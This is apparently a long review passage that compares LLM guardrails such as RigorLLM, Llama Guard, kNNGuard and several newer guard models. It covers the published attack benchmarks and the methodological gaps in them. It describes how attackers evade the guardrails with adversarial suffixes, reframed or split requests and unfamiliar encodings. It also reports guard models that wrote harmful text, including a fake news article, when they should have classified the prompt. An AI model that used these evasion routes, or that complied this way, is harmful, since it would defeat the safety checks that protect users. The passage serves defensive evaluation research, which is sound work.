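RigorLLM also had an advantage over Llama Guard because its stored examples include prompts from both datasets, while Meta had trained Llama Guard on other data. *R²-Guard* (2024), a paper on another guardrail that one of RigorLLM's authors co-wrote, suggests how much examples from the same dataset can help. It tested ToxicChat-T5, a small classifier trained on ToxicChat. On ToxicChat, this classifier had an AUPRC of 0.885 and Llama Guard had 0.698. On OpenAI's data they scored about the same, at 0.787 and 0.788. ToxicChat-T5 also needed only 0.06 seconds per prompt. Yuan and colleagues did not include ToxicChat-T5, so their tests cannot show whether RigorLLM makes better use of ToxicChat examples than an ordinary classifier does.

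RigorLLM's lead on OpenAI's dataset is too small to be sure of. Three papers report AUPRC scores for Llama Guard and OpenAI's service on this dataset, and the scores differ between papers by more than that lead.

| Measured by | Llama Guard | OpenAI's service | RigorLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inan and colleagues | 0.847 | 0.856 | – |
| Yuan and colleagues | 0.816 | 0.836 | 0.841 |
| *R²-Guard* | 0.788 | 0.870 | – |

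The differences may come from the choice of prompts, the version of OpenAI's service, or how each team turned Llama Guard's output into a score. RigorLLM's 0.841 is lower than the other two figures for OpenAI's service and the figure Inan and colleagues measured for Llama Guard.

F1 scores support a similar conclusion. *GuardReasoner* (2025), which describes a guard model that reasons before giving its verdict, reports an F1 of 0.790 for OpenAI's service on OpenAI's data, practically the same as RigorLLM's 0.791. On ToxicChat, it reports 0.616 for Llama Guard, close to the 0.609 that Yuan and colleagues found. RigorLLM therefore probably does outperform Llama Guard on ToxicChat, whatever the reason, but it may not outperform OpenAI's service on OpenAI's data.

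### Harmful requests with attacks attached

For the second kind of test, Yuan and colleagues tried 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, both unaltered and under four attacks. Three of the attacks each added a single adversarial suffix to all 100 requests. Two of these suffixes came from earlier researchers, who had optimised them on several open chatbots, and Yuan and colleagues made the third against Vicuna-7B. The fourth attack used a different method, which produced a separate string for each request against Llama 2.

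The measure was the detection rate, shown here in per cent at the default threshold of 0.5 for OpenAI's service and Perspective.

| | No attack | Published suffix 1 | Published suffix 2 | Suffix made on Vicuna | Separate string per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's service | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Perspective | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 94 | 47 | 54 | 64 | 66 |
| Llama Guard | 84 | 79 | 70 | 78 | 65 |
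| RigorLLM | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

RigorLLM missed one prompt in the whole table. NeMo Guardrails did almost as well on plain requests but lost 28 to 47 points under attack, the weakness RigorLLM was meant to avoid.

The attacks lowered Llama Guard's detection rate by 5 to 19 points, less than they lowered NeMo's. Llama Guard averaged 73% under the four attacks, about 27 points behind RigorLLM, but it was already 16 points behind on the plain requests. More than half of the gap therefore existed without any attack. Yuan and colleagues report that RigorLLM's detection rate is 33% higher than Llama Guard's. This figure is also relative, and it matches the average over all five columns, including the one with no attack.

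The very low scores for OpenAI's service call for some caution. *R²-Guard* also reports detection rates on AdvBench at a threshold of 0.5, and it gives OpenAI's service 64.5% on plain requests, compared with 6% in RigorLLM's tests. The papers may have used different versions of the service or different requests. Their rates for Llama Guard are close, at 82% and 84%.

A guardrail can catch all 100 prompts in a test and still miss others like them. One that missed 3% of such prompts would catch all of a random hundred about one time in twenty, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. Waibl and colleagues, who also used 100 texts for each category of harm, give a 95% interval of 96% to 100% for the catch rate of a guardrail that catches every one. At a million attacks a day, a 3% miss rate would mean 30,000 missed prompts a day.

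These calculations account only for the choice of requests. The test used only three suffixes, each on 100 requests, which is little evidence of how RigorLLM would handle a fourth. The 400 attacked prompts are also four versions of the same 100 requests, so they provide less information than 400 different requests would.

### Which part does the work?

Yuan and colleagues repeated the tests with one component of RigorLLM removed each time, a procedure called ablation. The first two columns of results are for OpenAI's data, and the last gives the range over the four attacks.

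| Version | AUPRC | F1 | Detection under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RigorLLM | 0.841 | 0.791 | 99–100% |
| Without kNN | 0.835 | 0.765 | 72–81% |
| Without Llama Guard's verdict | 0.813 | 0.731 | 99–100% |
| Without rewrites | 0.832 | 0.723 | 99–100% |
| Without the safe suffix | 0.842 | 0.784 | 96–100% |
| Llama Guard alone | 0.816 | 0.738 | 65–79% |

RigorLLM's ability to catch attacked prompts comes almost entirely from kNN. Without it, the remaining parts (Llama Guard, the safe suffix and the rewrites) catch only a few more of these prompts than Llama Guard alone. Removing Llama Guard's verdict makes no difference to the results under attack.

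The paper calls this version "RigorLLM w/o LlamaGuard", which is misleading because kNN still uses Llama Guard's last hidden state as the prompt's embedding. The ablation shows that RigorLLM can do without Llama Guard's classification, but it cannot show that RigorLLM would withstand an attack on Llama Guard's underlying network. Yuan and colleagues could have tested this by repeating the experiment with embeddings from an unrelated model.

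The safe suffix adds at most 4 points under attack. On OpenAI's data it hardly changes the AUPRC, which is 0.842 without the suffix and 0.841 with it. This is somewhat reassuring because the suffix's objective doesn't include harmless prompts, and a suffix that made them look as bad as harmful ones would have lowered the AUPRC.

Rewrites make no difference to detection under attack, perhaps because kNN already catches almost everything. On ordinary prompts, removing them lowers RigorLLM's F1 by 7 points, more than removing any other part, but lowers AUPRC by only 1 point. The ranking of prompts thus stays nearly the same while the classifications get worse. This is probably because averaging over the rewrites shifts the scores relative to the threshold, in which case choosing a new threshold might recover most of the lost F1.

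Yuan and colleagues report no ablation that removes the examples RigorLLM generates with Langevin dynamics. They do show that AUPRC rises with the number of generated examples per category. But AUPRC requires harmless prompts, and the attack test has none, so that plot must come from ordinary moderation. They credit "energy-enhanced" kNN with much of the robustness, but plain kNN on the collected examples might have caught the same attacks.

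On a single NVIDIA A6000 Ada chip, RigorLLM takes 1.02 seconds per prompt with three rewrites, and 0.96 seconds if kNN is removed. kNN, the part that stops the attacks, therefore adds only 0.06 seconds. Generating the rewrites and running Llama Guard on every version presumably take up most of the rest. A company worried only about attacks like these could drop the rewrites to get faster answers, but it would have to accept the lower F1 on ordinary prompts or adjust the threshold.

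### Strings made to fool other models

None of the attacks targeted RigorLLM. The suffixes came from searches for strings that make chatbots comply, and Yuan and colleagues then checked whether the same strings also fooled a guardrail. The attack closest to RigorLLM's own parts targeted Llama 2, the model on which RigorLLM's Llama Guard component is based.

How well an adversarial string evades a guardrail depends heavily on which model the attacker optimised it on. *R²-Guard* tests Llama Guard against one suffix optimised on Llama Guard itself and several optimised on other models. Llama Guard caught 82% of AdvBench requests with no attack, between 60% and 71% with the suffixes from other models, and 36% with the suffix made against it.

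RigorLLM uses Llama Guard for both of its scores, so this suffix would have been an obvious one to test. If kNN had still caught nearly everything, that would have supported the argument that an attack can change Llama Guard's classification without moving the prompt far in embedding space. Even then, an attacker could optimise a string against RigorLLM's combined score.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that strong adaptive attacks might succeed against RigorLLM in the future, and they leave the question to later research. They are less careful in the abstract, where they credit RigorLLM with "unparalleled resilience to jailbreaking attacks". Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that RigorLLM resists a few jailbreak strings that were not designed to beat it. Those strings are still a threat, because people who copy a published jailbreak usually do not know which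 guardrail they face.

The tests were easier for the safe suffix than for the rest of RigorLLM. Yuan and colleagues found the safe suffix on Vicuna-7B with the same search method that produced the three adversarial suffixes. One of those three targets Vicuna-7B alone, and the two published ones also target Vicuna models. The safe suffix was therefore optimized against strings similar to those used to test it. This makes little difference to the main result, since RigorLLM catches at least 96% without the safe suffix, but it weakens the evidence that the safe suffix would help against unfamiliar attacks.

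A similar problem could affect kNN, which matters more. RigorLLM's stored examples include the HEx-PHI instructions, and according to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, HEx-PHI takes some of its material from the researchers who made AdvBench. Some stored examples may therefore be near-copies of test requests, which a nearest-neighbour method finds most easily. Yuan and colleagues describe no check for overlap. Even without copies, the test requests would be easy to tell apart from the encyclopaedia questions that make up most of the stored harmless examples, because HEx-PHI and AdvBench both consist of short, blunt instructions to do something harmful.

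### No harmless prompts in the attack test

All 100 AdvBench requests are harmful, so a guardrail that blocked every text would have scored 100%. Yuan and colleagues give no false positive rate under attack. Without RigorLLM's threshold, a reader also cannot tell how readily it flagged text.

The RigorLLM paper also reports results for Perspective with a threshold of 0.2, which it calls impractical for real use. At that setting, Perspective flagged 38% of the plain requests but 72% of the same requests with the first published suffix attached. The suffix cannot have made the requests more harmful, so Perspective was probably reacting to the suffix itself and might have flagged a harmless prompt with the same suffix. RigorLLM already caught every plain request, so its score does not depend on such an effect, but it may react to suffixes too. Attaching the suffixes to harmless prompts would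 have shown whether either guardrail does this.

The ordinary tests do include harmless prompts, but they may have used a differently tuned guardrail than the attack test did. The preprint lists a different kNN weight for each of the three datasets. If the published results used those weights, no single version of RigorLLM produced both the F1 scores and the near-perfect detection under attack. A company has to pick one weight for all its traffic, and the paper does not report how any single weight performs on all three datasets.

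SmoothLLM, another defence, makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the results, a little like RigorLLM's rewriting. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), a benchmark of guardrails, found that SmoothLLM did badly on harmless prompts, which the original evaluation had not shown. The benchmark also found that guardrails based on language models generally have higher detection rates but more false positives.

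### Rewritten requests, long prompts and replies

All three shared suffixes add text to the request without changing the original wording. This suits kNN, which relies on the prompt's meaning staying the same. Yuan and colleagues did not test reframing or emotional framing, which change what the text appears to be about and could move it towards harmless neighbours.

R²-Guard detected harmful requests with adversarial suffixes much better than requests rewritten by another language model. It combines the scores of several classifiers using logical rules, such as the rule that instructions for self-harm also count as self-harm. It caught 100% of AdvBench requests with suffixes made to attack other models, and 97% with a suffix made to attack a smaller model trained to imitate R²-Guard. When another language model rewrote the requests, detection fell to 58% with one rewriting method and about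 37% with another. Llama Guard's detection fell to 49% and 10% with the same two methods.

Some of these misses may be correct verdicts. *R²-Guard* notes that rewriting can make a request less harmful, for instance by turning a gun into a water gun. Nobody counted how often this happened, so the detection rates for rewritten requests that were still harmful could be much higher than the measured rates. Still, a guardrail that caught nearly all suffix attacks detected far fewer requests when the wording changed, and RigorLLM was tested mostly on suffixes.

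Long prompts are another gap, because RigorLLM's stored examples are mostly short questions and instructions. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) studied a different nearest-neighbour guardrail and had to add separate stored examples for long texts to restore the guardrail's accuracy on them.

Yuan and colleagues present RigorLLM in their abstract as a guardrail for both inputs and outputs, but they test it only on prompts. For each part of RigorLLM, checking replies is a different task from checking prompts. kNN would have to compare a reply, which might be several paragraphs of instructions, with stored questions and requests. The safe suffix comes from a search for a string that stops a chatbot from agreeing to a request, but a finished reply contains no request. Llama Guard can check replies, but guard models in its family don't do so reliably. Waibl and colleagues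 found that Llama Guard 4 flagged between 42% and 87% of harmful replies, depending on the category of harm.

### Has anyone else tested RigorLLM?

As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a re-test of RigorLLM. *GuardReasoner*, a later paper, compares its guard model with 22 others, including Llama Guard and OpenAI's service, but not with RigorLLM. *R²-Guard* cites RigorLLM and uses much the same attack test, but doesn't include it in the comparison, even though the two papers share an author.

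Neither paper gives a reason, but one may be practical. Llama Guard is a single model that anyone can download and run, whereas RigorLLM needs stored examples, a suffix, a model to write paraphrases and a weight that seems to depend on the dataset. Yuan and colleagues released their code, so RigorLLM can be re-tested. The most useful test would keep the same weight and threshold throughout, attach the same strings to harmful and harmless prompts, and include attacks designed against RigorLLM itself.

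## When does comparing a prompt with known examples work?

kNN accounts for nearly all of RigorLLM's success against attacked prompts. It relies on the assumption by Yuan and colleagues that an attack leaves a request's meaning, and therefore its embedding, close to the original. But the position of the embedding depends on the model that computes it, and two texts with the same meaning can still end up far apart.

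### A map with three coordinates

Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, measuring how much a text is about theft, how much it is about office work, and how much gibberish it contains. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers without such clear labels, but the geometry works the same way.

A plain request about theft has the embedding (5, 0, 0). Adding noise moves the embedding to (5, 0, 2), and restating the request as an office task moves it to (2, 3, 0). The guardrail compares each version with six stored examples by cosine similarity, which RigorLLM's similarity constraint also uses. For the plain request and a stored example at (5, 1, 0), the dot product is 25 and the lengths are 5 and $\sqrt{26}$, so the similarity is $25 / (5 \times \sqrt{26}) \approx 0.98$.

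| Stored example | Label | Plain request | With noise | Restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0) | harmful | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| (4, 1, 0) | harmful | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| (4, 2, 0) | harmful | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| (2, 4, 0) | harmless | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| (1, 4, 0) | harmless | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| (1, 5, 0) | harmless | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.92 |

With *k* = 3, the plain request and the noisy one each have three harmful neighbours, so both get a harm score of 1. The restated request has three harmless neighbours and gets 0.

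The noise lowers every similarity by the same 7%, because no stored example contains gibberish. The order of the neighbours therefore stays the same, and would do so even with ten times as much noise. This is only true if the added text points in a direction unrelated to the stored examples. A string that pointed towards the harmless examples would change the order.

If a harmful request is split across several messages, each part might have an embedding like (1, 3, 0), close to the harmless examples. A guardrail that checks one message at a time could then miss the request, because it never computes an embedding for the whole request.

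### Older evidence from theory and images

Yuan and colleagues support their claim that kNN is robust by citing *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2018), but that paper's conclusions are more mixed than the citation suggests. It measures robustness at a point by the distance to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. Where harmful and harmless examples overlap, the robustness of kNN with a fixed *k* falls toward zero as the number of stored examples grows. As the region becomes more crowded, each point gets closer to a cluster with the opposite label, so a smaller move can change the vote.

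kNN approaches the robustness of the best possible classifier if *k* increases fast enough with the number of examples, but Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri consider the necessary values too high for practical use. They also note that using a single nearest neighbour is robust when examples with opposite labels are far apart and new points fall close to stored ones. Their own method therefore removes stored examples until opposite labels are well separated. RigorLLM does something close to the reverse, since it generates extra harmful examples without checking whether harmless prompts lie nearby.

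The theorem assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't show how robust RigorLLM is with a few thousand stored examples and the preprint's *k* of 16. It does suggest that errors are likely on subjects that come up in both harmful and harmless prompts.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, attacked kNN classifiers of handwritten digits. A vote among neighbours has no gradient to follow, so they replaced it with a smooth function of the distances to selected examples. They assumed an attacker who knows everything about the classifier, and measured how much an image had to change, on average, to be misclassified.

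Fooling plain kNN required changing an image by 2.19, compared with 2.83 for a neural network trained on attacked images. An earlier, weaker attack by the same researchers required a change of 3.32 to fool kNN and failed on 3% of the images. That result would have made kNN look more robust than the network.

Sitawarin and Wagner also tested three hybrids that, like RigorLLM, run kNN on a neural network's internal activity. Their attack succeeded on all 100 test images for every hybrid. With ordinarily trained networks, the attack needed changes of 1.26 to 1.75, not far from the 1.40 needed for such a network without kNN. Training the networks on attacked images raised this to between 2.30 and 2.46, still below 2.83.

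One result was more favourable to kNN. For one hybrid, an attacker needed an average change of 4.03 to make every neighbour belong to the wrong class, and people can see a change that large. A guardrail that blocks a prompt when even a few neighbours are harmful should therefore be harder to beat than one that needs a majority, though it would also block more harmless prompts.

### From pixels to words

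The numbers from digit images do not apply to text. An attacker cannot change a word by a small amount, as they can with a pixel's brightness, so they have to search through separate strings. In other ways, text gives the attacker more freedom, because a prompt can include any amount of extra text as long as the target model can still interpret the request, whereas the image attacks are designed to make the smallest possible change.

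The theorem also assumes that the attacker moves a point directly on the map. An actual attacker edits words, and the embedding model determines how far the point moves. Zenity Labs, a security company's research group, reports that edits that barely change a prompt's meaning can shift a language model's internal activity considerably, and that larger shifts are associated with more missed detections. This is a vendor's blog post about a different classifier, so it is weak evidence about RigorLLM, but it contradicts the idea that prompts with the same meaning always have nearby embeddings.

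Putting kNN after a neural network probably does not remove the network's weaknesses. *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models* (2025) found that optimised strings can mislead safeguards based on text embeddings, and that correcting an uneven spread in the embeddings helps defend against these strings.

### Noise, encoding and rewriting

In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of change on one guardrail. Reflex-Guard uses a small sentence encoder to turn each prompt into 384 numbers. A classifier trained on 26,000 prompts then converts these numbers into a harm score, with a default threshold of 0.25.

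| Kind of attack | Prompts | Mean score | Caught at 0.25 | Caught at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix noise | 60 | 0.79 | 100% | 100% |
| Encoded text, decoded first | 100 | 0.63 | 100% | 100% |
| Structurally rewritten request | 60 | 0.05 | 0% | 100% |

The first and last rows match the toy example. The encoded prompts are a special case because Reflex-Guard recognises one common encoding and decodes it before computing the embedding. Without this step it caught only 7% of the encoded prompts, so it would probably miss prompts in encodings it can't decode.

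These attack tests used a set of decision trees as the classifier, so the results are evidence about embeddings, not about voting among neighbours. Ahmed and colleagues also trained a kNN classifier on the same embeddings, with *k* = 5, but tested it only on prompts without these attacks. It had the highest precision of the seven classifiers, 96.3%, but the lowest detection rate, 86.0%, compared with 95.9% for the decision trees.

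Lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught every rewritten prompt, and Ahmed and colleagues report that it caused no false alarms because none of 2,000 harmless prompts scored above 0.027. This conflicts with their other results. At the default threshold, the same classifier had a precision of 95.2%, which on the test set they describe implies more than 100 false alarms among the 2,000 harmless prompts. Lowering the threshold can't reduce that number, so unless the two results come from different prompts, the false positive rate at 0.03 must be at least 5%. The exact rate is unknown.

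The scores for the rewritten prompts are inconsistent too. According to the paper, most fall between 0.019 and 0.023, but a threshold of 0.03 would miss those prompts.

Even if the zero is correct, it would not settle the question, because the harmless prompts were general instructions from the AlpacaEval dataset. A better test would use harmless requests with the same structure as the rewritten attacks. Ahmed and colleagues suggest applying the lower threshold only to prompts that show signs of this structure, such as a research framing. Most users would then avoid the extra false alarms, but people with real research questions would still get them.

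### kNNGuard and its hundred examples

Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026), in *kNNGuard*, dispense with training altogether. A developer supplies 50 prompts to allow and 50 to reject, and an unmodified language model provides the embeddings. In the configuration that *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* describes, the guardrail works as follows:

1. The language model reads the prompt, and the software records the last token's hidden state at nine of the model's layers.
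2. At each layer, the 13 nearest stored examples vote, and closer ones count for more.
3. The software averages the layers' scores, giving more weight to layers that separate the two groups of stored examples well.
4. A separate sentence encoder produces a second score from its own 13 neighbours.
5. If one score is clearly further from 0.5 than the other, the guardrail uses that score alone. Otherwise it blends the two.

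The vote in step 2 weights each neighbour by one divided by its distance $d_i$:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i y_i / d_i}{\sum_i 1 / d_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for an example to reject and 0 for one to allow. With one harmful neighbour at distance 0.1 and two harmless ones at 0.4, the weights are 10, 2.5 and 2.5, and the score is 10/15, or 0.67. Weighting the three neighbours equally would give 0.33.

The last step avoids RigorLLM's problem of having to choose one weight for all prompts. But it relies on the more confident score being right. If an attack made one score confidently wrong, that score could overrule the other.

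In *kNNGuard* (2026), Mindgard reports an average F1 of 87.4% across six domains for the guardrail it developed with Lancaster University. kNNGuard did best at keeping a chatbot on its subject, scoring 99.1% and 99.3% on two coding tests and 95.3% on medical prompts. If the average counts all six domains equally, the average for the other three (general safety, jailbreaks, and prompt injection, or planting instructions to override the developer's) is only about 77%.

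NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard V2 scored 79.2% on the safety-related domains that Mindgard considered relevant to it, so kNNGuard's higher overall average does not show that it is better at detecting harm. kNNGuard is much faster, at 47 milliseconds per prompt compared with 455, and preparing the hundred examples takes about eight seconds. This speed makes it attractive to a developer who wants to change what a chatbot will discuss.

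The threshold needs more care than the examples do, as *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) shows. This guardrail also applies kNN to last-token hidden states. When Azov and colleagues moved their settings to a new language model and stored the examples' hidden states from that model, F1 on text was 0.62. Choosing a new threshold raised it to 0.79. Even a threshold tuned for one model can behave differently on new prompts. Azov and colleagues chose thresholds that limited false positives to 0.1%, but in the final test the best version's false positive rate on text was 0.5%.

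### Long prompts

In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Niccolò Ronchetti tested kNNGuard on prompts of different lengths. He measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The results are averages over two language models.

| Prompts and stored examples | Hidden states | Both scores combined |
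|---|---|---|
| Up to 256 tokens, short examples | 0.742 | 0.778 |
| Over 1,000 tokens, short examples | 0.554 | 0.721 |
| Over 1,000 tokens, separate long examples | 0.722 | 0.886 |

Comparing hidden states was hardly better than guessing on long prompts. Hidden states change systematically as a text gets longer, so a long prompt can be far from every short example, whatever its topic. The sentence encoder reads only the first 256 tokens and was less affected.

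Giving long prompts their own set of 100 stored examples solved much of the problem. Mixing short and long examples in one set also helped with long prompts, but it made the guardrail worse on short ones. Ronchetti raised the hidden-state score to 0.828 by also reading the hidden state at every 256th token and averaging the two highest results.

These long prompts were easier than prompts with a hidden request would be. The harmful subject ran through the whole text, and the first, middle or last part alone was enough to rank most prompts correctly. Ronchetti did not test a single harmful sentence buried in a long harmless document.

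His second task was to detect answers that a given passage did not support. The sentence embeddings performed close to chance at every text length, probably because supported and unsupported answers are about the same topic. The hidden states reached 0.994 on short texts because the language model was instructed to check the answer and could compare it with the passage, so they could represent whether the answer was supported as well as its topic.

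RigorLLM uses hidden states of Llama Guard as its embeddings, which may separate some requests that a sentence encoder would confuse. But if the embeddings partly encode Llama Guard's verdict, an attack that changes the verdict could also move the embedding. Both points are inferences, since Yuan and colleagues did not measure how far attacks move their embeddings.

### What the stored examples have in common with the attack

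The choice of stored texts also determines which attacks resemble a stored example. RigorLLM stores mainly harmful requests, whereas *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) stores known jailbreaks. It compares a prompt with the three most similar jailbreaks, then has a language model check the prompt against summaries of known attack strategies, and finally checks the reply.

The full system caught every prompt that used either of two well-known role-play templates. A stored template resembles every later prompt that reuses it, even if the request inside is new. The system caught 70% to 91% of requests that another language model had repeatedly rewritten, depending on the rewriting method and the target model.

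However, the collection has to contain such examples. Chang and colleagues ran the system without first filling its collection and let it store attacks that only the output check had caught. Its detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80% after an average of 90 attack prompts.

Comparing a prompt with known examples works best when an attack leaves most of a known text intact, such as a familiar request with noise added or a published template with a new request inside. It works poorly when an attacker splits up a request, encodes it in an unfamiliar way or restates it as legitimate work, unless the collection contains similar harmful prompts and enough harmless ones to tell the two apart.

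RigorLLM's resistance to attacks has been measured only with a few adversarial strings. Its weakness against reframing is an inference from guardrails that use other embeddings, and the Llama Guard hidden states it uses might do better than a small sentence encoder. Researchers could test this by taking harmful requests that others have already reframed, pairing them with harmless requests in the same style, and checking which stored examples are nearest to each.

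## How do guardrails do on attacks they have not seen before?

A nearest-neighbour guardrail misses a restated request unless its collection contains something similar. Guard models don't store examples, but they learn from examples their developers collected, which can't include attacks that nobody has written yet. To see how much this matters, Young wrote new prompts and compared how guard models handled new and published ones.

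### Young's new prompts

Young tested ten guard models, all free to download, from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba, the Allen Institute for AI and a community developer. Of the 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from public datasets: harmful requests from JailbreakBench, two collections of jailbreaks, and ordinary messages to a chatbot. The other 145 were new, and just over half of them reframed a request as research (47) or corporate work (28). The rest included blunt orders to ignore the rules, borderline questions and a few emotional appeals.

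A verdict counted as correct if the guard model flagged a prompt labelled harmful or passed one labelled harmless. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on the public prompts and only 33.8% on the new ones. The other eight models in Young's comparison also did worse on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 45.6 percentage points. Requests framed as corporate work were the hardest. Across the models, 97% of verdicts on these requests were wrong, and the best model caught only a quarter of the requests.

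Two guard models sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard did so in 13.6% of its outputs and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%. In one case, Granite Guardian wrote a fake news article for someone who claimed to be studying journalism. Young suspects that such prompts trigger behavior from the models' earlier training as chatbots, and considers this worse than failing to flag a harmful prompt because the guardrail itself writes the harmful text.

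The danger depends on the application. Software that reads only the verdict would never show the answer to a user, but would need a rule for outputs without a verdict. Some answers were also harmless, such as a description of how a bank verifies transactions. Young counted these failures by searching automatically for long, conversational outputs and checked only a sample by hand.

Outputs without a verdict also make some accuracy figures hard to interpret. Granite Guardian 3.2 correctly flagged 49.9% of the harmful prompts, but it passed only 12.5%, according to Young's error analysis. The remaining 38% presumably received no usable verdict. An application that blocks prompts without a verdict would have stopped those too.

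### What the accuracy figures hide

The public prompts also include a larger share of harmless ones, about 500 of 1,300, compared with about 10 of the 145 new prompts. A guard model that passed every prompt would therefore classify 38% of the public prompts correctly but only 7% of the new ones. That gap of more than 30 points would look like poor generalisation, even though the model detects no harmful prompts in either set.

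Detection rates avoid this problem. Young does not give them separately for public and new prompts, but they can be worked out from the published figures. Qwen3Guard flagged 82.0% of the 935 harmful prompts, or about 767. It classified 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly (33.8%). If those 49 include all ten harmless prompts, it flagged 39 of the 135 harmful new ones, or 29%. The other 728 harmful prompts it flagged would then be among the 800 public ones, a rate of 91%.

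The same calculation for all nine models gives quite a different picture from the accuracy gaps.

| Guard model | Drop in accuracy (points) | Detection, public prompts | Detection, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57 | 91% | 29% |
| WildGuard-7B | 46 | 85% | 37% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 41 | 49% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 39 | 49% | 22% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 38 | 83% | 43% |
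| ShieldGemma-9B | 28 | 34% | 24% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26 | 22% | 19% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 10 | 59% | 47% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 7 | 51% | 46% |

Qwen3Guard's drop is even larger than Young reported. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy drops 26 points but its detection rate drops only 3, so the accuracy drop comes almost entirely from the mix of harmful and harmless prompts.

These figures assume that every guard model passed all ten harmless new prompts. This is reasonable for Qwen3Guard and LlamaGuard-3-8B, which passed 91% and 97% of all harmless prompts, but less so for LlamaGuard-3-1B and Granite Guardian 3.2, which passed about 65%. The assumption makes little difference to the main result, because Qwen3Guard's detection rate on the new prompts would be only 36% even if it had flagged all ten harmless ones.

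The paper's dataset counts are also inconsistent. The sources it lists contain 1,545 prompts, 610 of them harmless, but it gives the totals as 1,445 and 510. The two jailbreak collections have 500 and 200 prompts in one table and 401 and 299 in another. The calculation here uses 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts because those counts fit the reported accuracies.

For organisations expecting new attacks, Granite Guardian 3.3 looks like a better choice on Young's numbers than Granite Guardian 3.2 or LlamaGuard-3-1B. It caught nearly as many of the new prompts as those two and gave the wrong result on only 12% of harmless prompts, compared with 34% and 36%. Young suggests that the other two may be better because their accuracy dropped least, but a small drop is no advantage in itself, since a guard model that flags nothing has no drop in detection.

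### Were the new prompts harmful?

Young expected guardrails to block some prompts that many people would consider harmless. The published samples include a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, a toxicology student's question about the symptoms of poisoning, and a bereaved customer's request for a late refund. A guard model that allows the refund request has arguably made no mistake, since the request doesn't fall under violence, crime or any other usual category of harm. The sizes of the categories suggest that ten messages about mental health crises also counted as harmful.

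Young reports that the annotators agreed almost perfectly on the labels, with a kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and its maximum is 1. High agreement shows that the annotators applied the same standard, but the guard models' developers may have had a different one in mind.

Wrong labels probably explain part of Qwen3Guard's drop, but they would have to be very common to explain all of it. Qwen3Guard flagged about 39 of the 135 new prompts labeled harmful, which would be a 91% detection rate if only 43 were really harmful and the other 92 were mislabeled. Outsiders cannot easily relabel the whole set because Young withheld the detailed attack templates to prevent misuse. Young also wrote the prompts in styles expected to succeed, so they are not a fair sample of what attackers will try next.

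### Memorised prompts or familiar wording?

Young favors the explanation that the guard models overfit to public benchmarks, possibly because they trained on some of the test prompts. Such training, called contamination, would inflate the public scores. Young concedes that the results cannot prove it. Outsiders cannot check either, because the training data for Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4 is entirely in-house, as *TRACE* shows.

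Contamination is common. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, found at least 21% of the prompts from the Aegis 2.0 test in their own guard model's training data. They also report that the training data of NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard overlaps with the same test. The problem can start before safety training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that general language models, the kind that developers turn into guard models, can reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that are not in their input.

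How much overlap raises a score is less clear. Nemotron came first on the Aegis prompts with an F1 of 0.87, but four other guard models scored 0.86. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI's detector had a perfect F1 on a test that overlapped with public data and an F1 of zero on JailbreakBench, and interprets this as memorisation. However, ProtectAI built the detector to find prompt injection, and JailbreakBench consists largely of plain harmful requests, so the detector would fail there whether or not it had memorised anything. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found that it also caught none of the plain harmful requests in another collection.

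Fomin's main experiment shows that scores can fall without any contamination. He trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of language models, using 18 datasets of harmful and harmless prompts. When he mixed the datasets and held back some prompts from each, the AUROC was 0.996. When he held back a whole dataset at a time, it fell to 0.912. He kept the test prompts out of training both times, but only the first method let the classifier learn what each dataset looks like. Eleven of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognising one of them was enough to label its prompts correctly. A separate classifier named a prompt's dataset correctly 96.6% of the time.

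Fomin also tested Llama Guard, which caught 97% of plain harmful requests and 29% of jailbreaks. That fits LlamaGuard-3-8B's odd result in Young's study. Seven eighths of the harmful public prompts in that study were jailbreaks, so the model was already doing badly on public prompts before it was tested on new ones.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication of Young's study, and it separates wording from content. Karne took 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks and produced an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each. Language models checked that the aim had not changed between versions, and two people confirmed this on a sample. Karne set each guard model's threshold so that the model flagged 1% of ordinary chatbot prompts.

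| Guard model | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
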